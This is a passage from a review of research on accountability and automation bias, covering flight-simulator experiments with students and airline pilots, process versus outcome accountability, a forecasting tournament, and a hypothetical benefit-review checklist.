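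The order to verify every directive is the most interesting failure here, because it gave students a clear responsibility without making them accountable. They had no reason to expect that anybody would ask whether they had checked. If accountability reduces errors where this order did not, that would suggest that people need to expect to be asked whether they checked, not just know that they should.

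The training about errors looks more promising, but Skitka reports only errors for this experiment, not how crews responded when the aid was right. The trained crews may therefore simply have become more suspicious of all advice.

Two people might have noticed more than one person would, because both could watch the screen. Skitka also had reasons to expect the opposite. In an earlier experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Perhaps the temptation to leave the work to the other person cancelled out the benefit of having two people watching, or perhaps the multiplication problems kept the co-pilots too busy to help.

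Cummings recommends designing decision systems to involve as few people as possible, so that nobody can hide in a group and accountability does not erode. These results give that advice little support, since students working alone did no better than pairs. They do show that working with a partner is a poor substitute for being accountable, because a co-pilot can see a mistake but has no particular reason to demand an explanation, especially after missing the same event.

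### Making students accountable

The group's work on accountability goes back at least to *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (Heers, Marchioro and colleagues, 1994). The paper takes up one page of a conference's proceedings, which is hardly enough to describe an experiment's instructions and results, so it is mainly useful for showing when the research began.

In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported on studies of two populations in a simulated cockpit. Participants who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias. The title suggests that accountability caused the improvement, but comparing participants by how accountable they felt cannot establish this.

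Suppose an experimenter tells 50 of 100 students to expect an interview. Ten careless students in that group ignore the instruction, while ten conscientious students in the control group feel accountable anyway. If the experimenter then compares the 50 students who feel accountable with the 50 who do not, the ten conscientious students count as accountable and the ten careless ones do not. The students who feel accountable will therefore make fewer errors even if the instruction had no effect on anyone. Comparing the groups as originally assigned avoids this problem. The choice of comparison can change the conclusion, as it did in the study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues, where the accountability instruction itself had no significant effect.

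The 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick is the main evidence that telling people they are accountable can reduce automation bias. Earlier accountability experiments had mostly concerned judgments about other people, and the researchers wanted to find out whether accountability would also improve decisions made with a machine. According to Cummings, the students had to justify their strategies and outcomes in simulated flights. Those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better on the task as a whole.

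The improvement in overall performance helps to rule out general suspicion of the aid as the explanation. If accountability had merely led students to ignore the aid, their commission errors would have disappeared, but their overall performance should have dropped towards that of the baseline students who had no aid. Their performance rose instead, so accountable students seem to have kept most of the benefit of the aid's correct prompts while catching more of its mistakes, as they would if they had become better at telling the two apart.

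Extra effort could produce part of the same result. A student who expects an interview may try harder at everything, including events that the aid announces correctly, and so score better overall without getting better at telling right directives from wrong ones. But students made fewer errors on events where the aid was silent or wrong, which shows that at least some of the effort went into watching the gauges and the map.

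Accountability also had limited room to raise scores. On the baseline figures, the average student with the aid lost 2.44 correct responses because the aid was silent and 3.92 because it was wrong. Preventing all these errors would have raised the score from about 89 to about 95. A large reduction in automation bias could therefore produce only a modest improvement in the overall score.

It probably matters that students were accountable for accuracy or for overall performance, since either gives them a reason to check whether the aid is right. Wilkins points out that nobody can attend to every part of a complicated system, and suggests that designers may need to direct accountability towards particular duties. But if an airline held its pilots accountable mainly for delays and fuel consumption, they would have no new reason to check an engine warning against the gauges.

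Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described accountability as a "pressure to attend to more information" and to combine it in more complicated ways. This fits their results, but it defines accountability by its intended effect. As the dilution experiment showed, people who expect an interview sometimes take in more information and judge worse because of it. Students in the flight task avoided this problem because nearly everything on the screen was relevant and the correct response to each event was fixed in advance.

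### Why checking was easy in the simulator

In several other ways, too, the student experiments gave accountability a good chance to work.

The gauges and map were never wrong, and the students knew it, so they could settle any disagreement with the aid at a glance. A radiologist who doubts a program's reading of a scan can look at the scan again, but has no instrument that shows for certain whether there is a tumour. Expecting questions might make the radiologist look for longer without getting any closer to the right answer. The assumption that instruments are always right is less artificial in aviation. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012), in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a report for the American aviation authorities, argue that pilots of highly automated aircraft work mainly with exact data from electronic systems rather than with uncertain cues such as the look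 of a runway. These pilots mainly need to use all the relevant data and notice when they conflict, which is close to what the students had to do. However, real instruments occasionally fail, and pilots have to consider that possibility.

The aid also failed often. In the baseline experiment, it was silent or wrong 12 times in about 67 minutes of flying, about once every five and a half minutes. A student who caught one mistake had a reason to look for more. An operator whose aid fails once a year gets no such reminders. After a manager's warning, that operator might check carefully for a week, find nothing, and reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. Frequent failures let experimenters study errors without a long wait, but they may make accountability look more effective than it would be with a more reliable aid.

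The instructions gave students a fair idea of what an interviewer would want to hear, but experiments on accountability work best when participants do not know the listener's views. The experimenters had explained that the aid made mistakes and the gauges did not, so "I checked the gauge" was obviously a better answer than "the computer told me to". Students could have satisfied the interviewer just by doing as the instructions implied. The reduction in errors was still real, and an employer could give staff the same information. But the experiment tested accountability to someone who openly doubted the aid, while many people at work answer to managers who have just bought one and may want it used.

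Wilkins also objects that in earlier studies of accountability with automation, the researcher acted as an authority figure and was present during the session. People are more compliant when an authority is nearby, so some of the effect attributed to a future interview may have come from the researcher's presence. Supervisors do not usually sit next to the people they supervise. The objection would be stronger if the control group had worked without an experimenter, because someone who is present for both groups cannot alone explain a difference between them. However, the experimenter's presence could make the threat of an interview more vivid than a memo from head office would.

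Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, as Wilkins also notes, because these experiments were short. Mosier and her co-authors observe in the 2012 report that people are bad at monitoring anything for long periods, but the laboratory sessions lasted only an hour, with a break in the middle. A student can keep up an unusual effort for that long, but a pilot would have to do so on every flight, including the hundreds on which the aid makes no mistakes. Pilots have also usually been answerable to an airline and its regulators for years before an experimenter tells them they will be interviewed.

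## Flight-simulation experiments with airline pilots

In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick also tested the effect of accountability on working airline pilots. Telling pilots that they would have to justify how they flew made no significant difference to their performance. However, pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable had checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Later accounts have often emphasized the second result more than the first.

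### What the experimenters told the pilots

The pilots normally flew "glass cockpit" airliners, in which electronic displays have replaced most dials. For the experiment they used a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of a pilot's work. Aviation Today described pilots making simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The magazine did not name the study, but its account fits this one.

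In their 2012 report, Mosier and colleagues described what each group heard.

| | Accountable pilots | Non-accountable pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the study | To analyse the pilot's performance in heavily automated cockpits | To analyse the pilot's role in heavily automated cockpits |
| Monitoring | Experimenters would watch and evaluate how they used the automated systems, and collect data | The data-collection computer had broken down, so there would be no performance data |
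| Afterwards | An interview in which they would have to justify their performance and strategies | No mention of an interview |

For the non-accountable group, the experimenters also turned off the screens at their observation station while the pilot was in the room, and pointed the video camera away.

As in Wilkins's experiment, the control group was less accountable than pilots usually are, because airliners carry flight recorders and the simulator supposedly recorded nothing. That should have made an effect of accountability easier to find.

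The students whose errors fell had been accountable for accuracy or overall performance. The pilots expected an interview in which they would have to justify their use of the automated systems, which was less clearly focused on the aid's mistakes. Some pilots may have taken this as a reason to double-check those systems, and others as a reason to show that they could use them smoothly.

### A fire warning without a fire

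At one point, the engine indication and crew alerting system, which displays engine readings and warnings, showed a false message of an engine fire. While preparing for the flight, the pilots had been reminded of five other signs of fire they could look for. Aviation Today reported that virtually all of them shut the engine down anyway. Yet on a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

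This test isolated trust in a warning better than the 1992 checklist experiment, in which one engine really was on fire and the pilots had to work out which one.

The magazine presented the result as a gap between what pilots say and what they do. Mosier (2009) reported in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that pilots remembered seeing several of the other signs of fire and used them to justify the shutdown, although none had been present. The researchers called this phantom memory and found it again in a study published in 2001. Some of the pilots who shut down the engine therefore probably believed they had followed their own rule.

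Mosier attributes this to experienced pilots' tendency to see what they expect to see. A pilot who has learned that a fire message comes with a warning light and a rising temperature may perceive all three when only the message is there. But the pilots could have filled in the missing signs later, when asked to explain the shutdown. Memories collected after the flight cannot show which explanation is right, and the difference matters for accountability. If the pilots never looked, expecting an interview might have made them look, but if they looked and saw a light that was not on, a second look might not have helped much.

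Either way, phantom memories are a problem for anyone who relies on interviews to hold pilots accountable. An honest pilot could give a detailed and sensible justification based on signs of fire that never appeared. The interviewer would need a recording of the displays to discover the mistake.

The event was also hard to check. The evidence against a fire was mostly the absence of expected signs, and a light that has not come on attracts less attention than a gauge in its red zone. By contrast, pilots who received openly contradictory information in a 2007 experiment that Mosier describes took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. A fire warning puts pilots under this kind of time pressure, and expecting an interview does not give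 them more time.

### The pilots who felt accountable

After the flights, the pilots also reported how accountable they had felt for their performance and for how they worked with the automation. According to Mosier and colleagues, those who felt more accountable were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other information, and they made fewer omission errors.

The benefit they describe is limited to omission errors. In other summaries, the pilots who felt accountable simply made fewer errors, which suggests that they also resisted wrong advice better. But if virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, nearly all of those who felt accountable must have done so too. Feeling accountable may have improved their monitoring, but it cannot have protected many of them from the most dramatic error in the experiment.

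The experiment provides little evidence for the usual interpretation, which is that accountability works on professionals once they have internalized it. In the words of the 2012 report, accountability should be "internalized rather than imposed". This interpretation may still be true.

The experimenters did not assign pilots to feel accountable, so the feeling may not have caused the lower number of errors. Conscientiousness could explain both, as it could for the students who felt accountable. Knowledge of the automated system could also explain both. Pilots who understand the system well know which displays to compare, and they may feel more answerable for the result because they could have caught a mistake.

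Checking the displays could also have made the pilots feel accountable. They answered the questionnaire after flying, and those who had just spent the flight comparing displays had good reason to describe themselves as accountable for how they had used the automation. Some of the pilots misremembered what the displays had shown, so their reports of their own state of mind an hour earlier may also be unreliable.

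The researchers made this comparison after the planned one had found nothing significant. Exploring the data this way is legitimate and can produce good ideas for the next experiment. But there are many ways to group pilots by their questionnaire answers, and some will produce differences by chance.

The instruction may have failed to reduce errors because it did not make the pilots feel more accountable. In that case, the experiment does not show how to produce the feeling that is supposed to help. Alternatively, the pilots may have felt more accountable, but the feeling had little effect on their errors.

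The sample was also small, so the experiment may have missed an effect of the instruction. Suppose an experiment had 12 pilots in each group, and six of the non-accountable pilots missed a particular problem. If only three of the accountable pilots missed it, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 40% of the time. Even a fall from six to one would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Observing each pilot through several events helps, but a small experiment can still easily miss a moderate effect. The pilots' result therefore does not show that accountability has no effect on professionals. It also does not show that pilots differ from students, because effects of similar size can produce one significant result and one non-significant result.

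### Do pilots already feel answerable?

The explanation most favourable to accountability is that pilots already feel accountable because of their jobs, and in a real aircraft they also share their passengers' risk. An interview with researchers who have no power over their licences might add almost nothing. On this view, the students improved because they had so little at stake to begin with, while the pilots were already about as careful as accountability could make them.

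This would also explain why the other pilots did not become noticeably careless when the computer was broken and the camera was turned away. Habits built up over years of flying should last through an afternoon without a recording.

The explanation that the pilots already felt accountable fits less well with the questionnaire. If they had all felt fully accountable, they should have given much the same answers, leaving no less accountable group to compare with the others. Some pilots evidently felt less accountable than their colleagues, and an interview should have influenced them. A defender of the explanation could reply that a short instruction cannot change an attitude that years of working for an airline have not. That is plausible, but it makes internalized accountability close to a personality trait, which an airline might select for but could not easily create.

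The pilots could have been more careful, since they shut down a healthy engine because of one message. If they already felt accountable, that did not prevent the error.

Mosier and colleagues recommend that airlines build a culture that supports accountability for how pilots make decisions, and give pilots enough training to know which indicators to check and where to find them. The training may matter more than the culture. Mosier gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. Its pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which "–33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit a mountain several miles short of the airport. The pilots already had as strong a reason to be careful as any interview could have given them, but they needed to notice that a familiar-looking number meant something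 else.

The 2012 report also suggests that two pilots could learn to question each other's judgments during the flight, for example by asking whether they had looked for evidence against the first diagnosis. This is closer to ordinary accountability. A pilot who has to answer "what else tells us it's a fire?" before touching the engine controls would have to look for the other signs while there was still time to act on them. In the student experiments a second person made no difference, but nobody had told that person to ask for reasons. The suggestion comes from general research on decision making, and the 1998 experiment did not test it.

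### More experience, more errors

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the study found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones. The 2012 report describes a positive correlation between experience and automation bias in general. It also mentions a 1994 experiment by Riley, in which experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying inappropriately on automated systems after the systems had failed.

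The pilots with the longest careers missed more errors, though they had been accountable for longest. This casts some doubt on the idea that years of being answerable protect professionals. But these pilots had also seen automation work correctly for longest, which gave them good reason to check it less.

Mosier and colleagues offer another explanation. In the physical world, experts save time by recognizing patterns, as when a pilot can tell from the view out of the window that it is time to start descending. This skill is less useful with electronic displays, because the same figure can mean different things in different modes and relevant data may be on another page. When something goes wrong, an expert has to work through the data step by step, much as a novice does. An expert who relies on recognition instead may see a complete pattern before checking all the data, as the pilots who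 remembered nonexistent signs of fire seem to have done.

Experience, like accountability, was not randomly assigned. Senior pilots are older, and many learned to fly on aircraft with very different displays. The pattern also does not hold in every profession. Jovchevski and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which less experienced radiologists reading mammograms were more likely than their more experienced colleagues to follow an AI system's recommendations. Inexperienced radiologists may follow an aid because they doubt their own reading, while experienced pilots may follow one because it has so rarely been wrong in the past.

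Experience could partly explain the result for internalized accountability. Junior pilots made fewer omission errors, and they may also feel more closely watched. If they do, some of the apparent benefit of feeling accountable could come from being less experienced.

### How later writers describe the result

Short accounts of this research tend to omit that experimentally imposed accountability made no significant difference. The 1996 conference summary by Burdick and colleagues gives results only for participants who felt accountable. In 2009 Mosier reported that pilots with a higher internalized sense of accountability had made fewer errors, and took this to suggest that accountability encourages more analytical thinking. She did not mention the result for imposed accountability.

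The 2012 report is more complete because it gives both results. Mosier and colleagues call them "partial support" for accountability as a remedy for professional pilots, which is generous because the randomized comparison did not support it and the correlation has several other explanations. They also combine the pilots with the students and conclude that interventions emphasizing accountability may help, although nearly all the evidence for that conclusion comes from the students.

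Other researchers often learn of this work through Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Jovchevski and colleagues summarise the review as listing how accountability for a task is distributed as one of several influences on automation bias, alongside workload, time constraints and individual differences. The only experiment to try making working pilots more accountable did not find that it reduced errors, although readers of such a list could easily assume that employers can reduce errors this way.

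No later experiment seems to have randomly assigned airline pilots to be accountable or not for their use of automation. When Mosier and colleagues reviewed possible remedies 14 years later, the student and pilot experiments were still the only ones they could draw on about accountability with automated aids. Researchers have since told radiologists that an AI system's output would be saved. This affects what a later reviewer could use against them, but it is different from asking them to explain a decision.

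## Answering for the method or for the result

The pilots in the 1998 experiment expected to justify both how well they had flown and how they had used the automation. An airline could instead judge pilots only by how the flight went (outcome accountability) or only by how they reached their decisions (process accountability).

Results depend partly on luck, and an operator who follows a good automated aid without checking it will usually get good results. If the aid is right in 95% of cases, that operator has about a 60% chance of getting through ten cases without a mistake, so a supervisor who sees only the results will often be unable to tell the operator from a careful one. Carelessness takes longer to show up in the results when the aid is more accurate. Over 50 cases, the chance of a clean record is about 8% with this aid, but about 60% with one that is right 99% of the time.

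A supervisor who judges the method can object to a missing check after a single case, even if the aid was right, and can excuse an operator who checked properly and was unlucky. But the supervisor usually sees only traces of the method, such as notes, ticked boxes or a later explanation, so operators have a reason to produce good traces. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability in organisations, points out that people concentrate on whatever the evaluator looks at. This is a particular risk with process accountability, because organisations mostly care about the method only as a way to get good results.

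Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, who compared the two kinds of accountability in 1996, suggested other reasons why the effects might differ. People who answer for results may feel that they can't control whether they succeed, and the stress may harm their judgment. They also get no guidance, and Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. The stress explanation has little support so far. Sluga knew of only one study that had measured stress under both kinds of accountability, and it found similar levels. There is more evidence that people think more deliberately when they have to explain their method.

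### Early experiments that favoured process accountability

Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw published one of the first comparisons in 1992. They tested six techniques for stopping people from putting more resources into a failing project, including setting minimum targets. Decision makers accountable for their method committed less to the project, while those accountable for the outcome tended to commit more. This makes sense because abandoning a project turns a possible failure into a certain one, so someone who answers only for the result may prefer to gamble on a recovery. The decision to stop is easier to defend when people are judged on their method.

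However, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to replicate the finding in two experiments. The first followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, and the second used a stronger accountability manipulation and more participants. Accountability had no effect in either. The entry *Deescalation strategies* in FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists no other attempt. Escalation itself has replicated somewhat better. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's original 1976 experiment on personal responsibility.

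In the experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, participants judged other people's attitudes and estimated how likely each judgment was to be right. Those accountable for their method were more accurate and better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. But they were also more likely to use irrelevant information, as were the accountable participants in Tetlock and Boettger's dilution experiment. The size of the benefit is hard to compare with later work because the article lacks some of the averages and standard deviations needed to calculate it.

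Sluga lists about fifteen comparisons of process and outcome accountability, on subjects from sales negotiations to auditing. Most favour process accountability, but other researchers have rarely tried to replicate them. If journals prefer positive results, the published record could make the advantage look larger and more reliable than it is.

### Rules that people can explain

De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, challenged the view that process accountability is always better than outcome accountability. Their participants played marketing managers and predicted the popularity of phone models for elderly people that varied in colour, size, shape and keyboard layout. After each prediction, participants saw the model's actual popularity, so they could learn from experience.

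Participants in the process group expected to see one of the phones again and justify how they judged its popularity. They would be evaluated only on the quality of that justification, while the outcome group would be evaluated only on accuracy. In both groups, some randomly chosen participants could earn a bonus based on their evaluation.

De Langhe and colleagues used two kinds of task. In an elemental task, each feature adds a fixed amount to the phone's popularity, so people can work out what each feature is worth and add up the values. In a configural task, the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, blue might make a curved phone more popular but a rectangular phone less popular. Adding up the values doesn't work in this task, and people do better by remembering similar phones.

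Process accountability consistently improved judgments in the elemental tasks but not in the configural ones. According to de Langhe and colleagues, having to justify the method helps people find and apply a rule but does not improve judgments that rely on memory of past cases. The effect also varied with participants' analytical intelligence and their preference for rational thinking.

Sluga repeated the elemental task with students from the same university's participant pool, and had one of the original researchers review the materials. The process group was again more accurate than the outcome group, but the difference was only about half as large as in the original and could have been due to chance. People in the process group knew somewhat more about which features mattered. They also seemed to take longer over each prediction, but by less than half a second. They were no better calibrated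 than the outcome group, contrary to what Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had found.

For half of Sluga's participants, two of the four features in the task were useless. Given the dilution effect, process accountability might have done worse here, because people who have to justify a prediction may look for meaning in every feature. Sluga found no sign of this. Feedback may have limited the effect, since Sluga's participants received it on more than a hundred predictions, whereas Tetlock and Boettger's participants never learned whether their guesses about Robert's grades were right.

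Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, tested whether process accountability makes people rely more on rules and less on remembered cases. In their experiment, however, process accountability changed neither how people made their judgments nor how accurate those judgments were.

In the student flight simulator, participants could check the aid with a simple rule, which was to believe the gauge if the two disagreed. Process accountability should suit a rule like this, which people can easily learn and explain. Knowing when to trust an AI system is often more like the configural task. A program that reads chest X-rays might be reliable for most patients and most scanners, but unreliable for patients with a pacemaker on one older scanner. A radiologist may learn to recognise such cases without being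 able to state the rule, and having to justify each decision may not help.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Nearly all these experiments were short, and in some tasks the experimenters knew in advance what a good method would be. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied a harder problem for longer. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to outcome accountability, process accountability or an equal mix of the two in a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could change their forecasts until the answer was known.

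Everyone first took a 90-minute forecasting course, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened. The outcome group's scores depended only on accuracy, while the process group's depended on how they worked. Chang and colleagues told the process group that bad luck on a question would not count against them.

Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament: updating forecasts often, including links in written justifications, clicking on news stories and writing analytical comments. Forecasters did not know exactly which habits counted. For the other half, other trained forecasters rated how useful and well reasoned the justifications were. On average, about 11 people rated each justification.

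The Brier score measures accuracy on a scale from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in a wrong answer. The first column of figures below gives the score of each group's averaged forecasts. The second converts that score into the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on a yes-or-no question to get the same score. The last shows how often people changed their own forecast after reading a justification.

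| Forecasters answered for | Brier score (lower is better) | Equivalent probability | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |
| Both equally | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |

The process group made the least accurate forecasts but wrote the most persuasive justifications. Its justifications still helped readers. When readers changed their forecasts, the new forecasts were more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement was similar whichever group the writer belonged to.

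The accuracy gap between the process and outcome groups was smaller for individual forecasters than for the groups' averaged forecasts, and the individual gap was not significant on a second measure of accuracy. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on questions asked early in the season, but those in the outcome group did better on later ones. An hour-long experiment would probably have missed this difference.

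Forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines were more accurate in every group, so the guidelines were not obviously bad. Rewarding people for good habits may just be less effective than rewarding them for accuracy. Someone who wants to look diligent, rather than be accurate, may update a forecast even when the news hasn't changed.

The two groups also received different feedback. Forecasters in the outcome group got an accuracy score whenever one of their questions was settled, about three times a month. Those in the process group learned what had happened, but did not get a detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended. The mixed group received both kinds of score, and its individual members were about as accurate as those in the outcome group. So the process group may have been less accurate partly because it lacked accuracy scores during the season, and not only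 because it did not have to answer for them.

Users of automated aids often get even less feedback than these forecasters. A radiologist may not learn for years that a scan contained an early tumour, and a recruiter never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. People cannot learn much from outcome accountability if they don't know the outcomes.

### Does the difficulty of the task explain the results?

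Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results with a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate experiments. They included nine experiments from seven articles, among them the forecasting tournament and the phone task. Overall, performance did not differ significantly between process and outcome accountability (0.09 standard deviations in favour of outcome accountability, 95% confidence interval from 0.21 in its favour to 0.03 against it).

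Sharon and colleagues also divided the experiments by task difficulty. Outcome accountability was better by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments with complex tasks, while process accountability was better by 0.96 in the three with simple tasks. They suggest that complex tasks already take up most of people's attention, so having to monitor and explain their method as well overloads them.

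The analysis only weakly supports this explanation. Two reviewers rated each task from 0 to 3 on three aspects of complexity, and no task scored above 1 on any of them. The "complex" tasks had total scores of 2 or 3 out of 9. The reviewers also classified the phone task as complex, although de Langhe and colleagues had found the advantage of process accountability in the simple version of that task.

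Sharon and colleagues also report a total of 1,080 participants, but the group sizes they list add up to 1,362. One experiment appears to have nobody in its process group, and another has exactly the same group sizes as the forecasting tournament. Some experiments measured errors, so a lower score was better, and Sharon and colleagues do not explain how they combined these with scores where higher was better. A mistake here would reverse the direction of an experiment's result. Even within the simple and complex categories, the results varied far more than chance would explain, so difficulty cannot fully explain the differences.

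Whether the evaluator knows a good method may matter more. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers ran two experiments in which students predicted how well job applicants would perform. According to Sluga, process accountability led to worse predictions than outcome accountability when it required people to follow a specific standard that did not suit the task. Participants who answered for results were free to abandon that standard.

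Process accountability therefore seems most likely to work better than outcome accountability when people can learn a rule and explain it, and when the evaluator either leaves the method open or asks for a good one. Sluga's replication suggests that the advantage is modest even then. It can disappear when people rely on memory of similar cases, and outcome accountability can work better when the required method is wrong or when people have months of feedback to help them find a better one.

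### What the students in the flight simulator had to answer for

In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 experiment, students made fewer errors with the aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both are results, so the experiment is better evidence for outcome accountability than for process accountability.

The classification is imperfect, because Cummings writes that the students in the 2000 experiment had to justify their strategies as well as their outcomes. Preparing to explain a strategy may have contributed to the improvement. But the experiment cannot show how much it contributed, or whether students would have made fewer errors if they had answered only for their method.

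Other experiments with automated aids also compare some form of accountability with little or none:

| Experiment | What accountable participants expected to answer for | Kind of accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students in a flight simulator | Overall performance or accuracy, with strategies also to justify | Mainly outcome |
| Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots | Performance and strategies in using the automation | Both |
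| Wilkins, students in a hospital scheduling game | Strategies | Process |
| Kupfer and colleagues, choosing job applicants | Reasoning behind the choice | Process |

Comparing the rows can't show which kind of accountability works better, because the participants, tasks and aids all differed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes another experiment, in which students searched for targets in simulated combat, but it too compared accountability with no accountability. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned users of an automated or AI aid to process or outcome accountability and compared the two.

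Chang and colleagues cite a 1999 flight-simulation study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as finding that outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising than process accountability did. This appears to be a mistake. Nobody was accountable in the baseline flight experiment by Skitka's group, and the group's accountability experiment tested students rather than pilots.

Without a direct comparison, we can only predict what each kind of accountability would do. People who answer only for results should check an aid when checking is quick and reliable, as it was in the flight simulator. If the aid is better than they are and its advice is hard to check, they should probably just follow it. For example, the people in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment would have done better by always accepting the advice. Outcome accountability might therefore increase both correct decisions and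 commission errors. An online car dealer might accept that, but a hospital that employs a radiologist specifically to catch the computer's mistakes would not.

People who answer for their method have more reason to check even a very reliable aid. They might catch more of its mistakes, but they might also reject more of its good advice, so an experiment would have to measure both effects. The process and outcome groups should have the same kind of interview and the same feedback. Otherwise, as in the forecasting tournament, the groups would differ in more than what they had to answer for.

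### A checklist can produce a check or only a record

Suppose a city office uses an AI system to recommend whether to grant housing benefit. For each application, a human reviewer has to complete a checklist, ticking one box to confirm that they opened the applicant's payslips and another to confirm that they compared them with the income the system used. The checklist also has a space for the reviewer's reason for accepting or rejecting the recommendation. In a batch of 200 applications, the system wrongly recommends refusing ten because it counted a payslip twice in each.

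A careful reviewer opens the payslips, adds them up and catches most of the ten mistakes. A hurried one reads the system's summary, ticks both boxes and writes "income above the limit" wherever the system recommends refusal. Both hand in 200 complete checklists, so a manager who audits the checklists for completeness would give both reviewers full marks, and might prefer the hurried one because they finished sooner.

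The checklist could still help a reviewer who had never thought of opening the payslips, or who sometimes forgot. This is the most favorable case for process accountability, because the check is simple, takes a minute and reveals the mistake. But reviewers who want to save time can satisfy the manager without doing the check.

Longer explanations would not necessarily solve the problem. In Sluga's phone experiment, the length of participants' written justifications was almost unrelated to their prediction errors (a correlation of 0.06). A false record may also be an honest mistake, because a tired reviewer could misremember opening a payslip, just as the pilots remembered signs of fire that had never appeared.

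A better checklist would ask for something that reviewers can know only if they have looked. For example, it could require them to enter the total from the payslips before the system shows its own figure. The manager could then compare the entered totals with the payslips in a random sample of files. Every file in the sample would give evidence of whether the reviewer had done the check, even where the system was right. Radiologists can do something similar by recording their own reading before they see the computer's. Mock jurors have been more lenient towards radiologists who read a scan both before and after seeing the AI's output.

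Looking only for wrong decisions would be much less efficient. If the manager picked 20 of the 200 files at random, there would be about a one in three chance that they included none of the system's ten mistakes, in which case the hurried reviewer would appear to have made no errors.

Even a well-designed checklist covers only the mistakes its designer thought of. If the system also misread the number of children in a household, a reviewer who answered only for the income check would have no particular reason to notice, but one who answered for the final decision might, if someone eventually discovered the wrong decisions. Instead of waiting for appeals, the office could occasionally add test applications with known answers, some with wrong recommendations and some with right ones. Reviewers would then answer for results in cases where they couldn't do well by always following the system,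 and the office could see whether they were catching the system's mistakes or just rejecting more of its advice.

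## Later laboratory experiments with automated aids and AI advice

Nobody seems to have exactly repeated Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's student experiment of 2000. Later researchers changed the task, the aid and the wording of the instructions, and some offered money instead of announcing an interview. Most also measured something other than the omission and commission errors counted in 2000, so their results rarely confirm or contradict the earlier finding directly.

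### Finding targets with an unreliable aid

The closest follow-up, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), appeared 17 years later. Shah and Bliss asked 52 undergraduates to identify targets in simulated combat, where a mistake can mean firing on one's own side or missing an enemy. An automated aid gave advice that was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

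Shah and Bliss suggest that accountability may offset the harm from an unreliable aid. Accountable students may have examined each target more carefully and noticed when the aid was wrong. But the difference in performance between students with reliable and unreliable aids would also disappear if accountability led students to ignore the aid, because someone who ignores an aid performs the same however reliable it is.

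Suppose that students working alone identify 70 of 100 targets correctly, and that students who always follow the aid get 60 right with the worse aid and 80 with the better one. If accountable students stop using the aid, they all get about 70, which is ten more than before for those with the worse aid and ten fewer for those with the better one. The difference in scores between the two groups disappears, but nobody has become better at judging advice, and the average score is unchanged.

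A count of all identification errors, without separate figures for right and wrong advice, can't show which of these happened. The sample was also small for this kind of result. If the students were evenly divided, each combination of aid and instruction had only 13, and showing that accountability changes the difference between two aids takes more people than showing a simple difference between two groups. Wilkins cites the experiment as evidence that accountability reduces omission and commission errors, but the disappearance of the difference between the aids can't establish that.

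### Sharing staff with a computer partner

In Wilkins's hospital game, half the students expected an interview and the other half believed the computer was recording nothing. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) later published the experiment as *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*.

Each student ran one hospital while a computer agent ran another. A nurse and a doctor took 45 seconds to treat a patient, and a nurse and a surgeon took 60. Students could give staff to the agent, which shared its own staff about as freely as they did. Every four minutes the rush of patients moved from one hospital to the other, so it made sense to lend staff in quiet periods and borrow them in busy ones.

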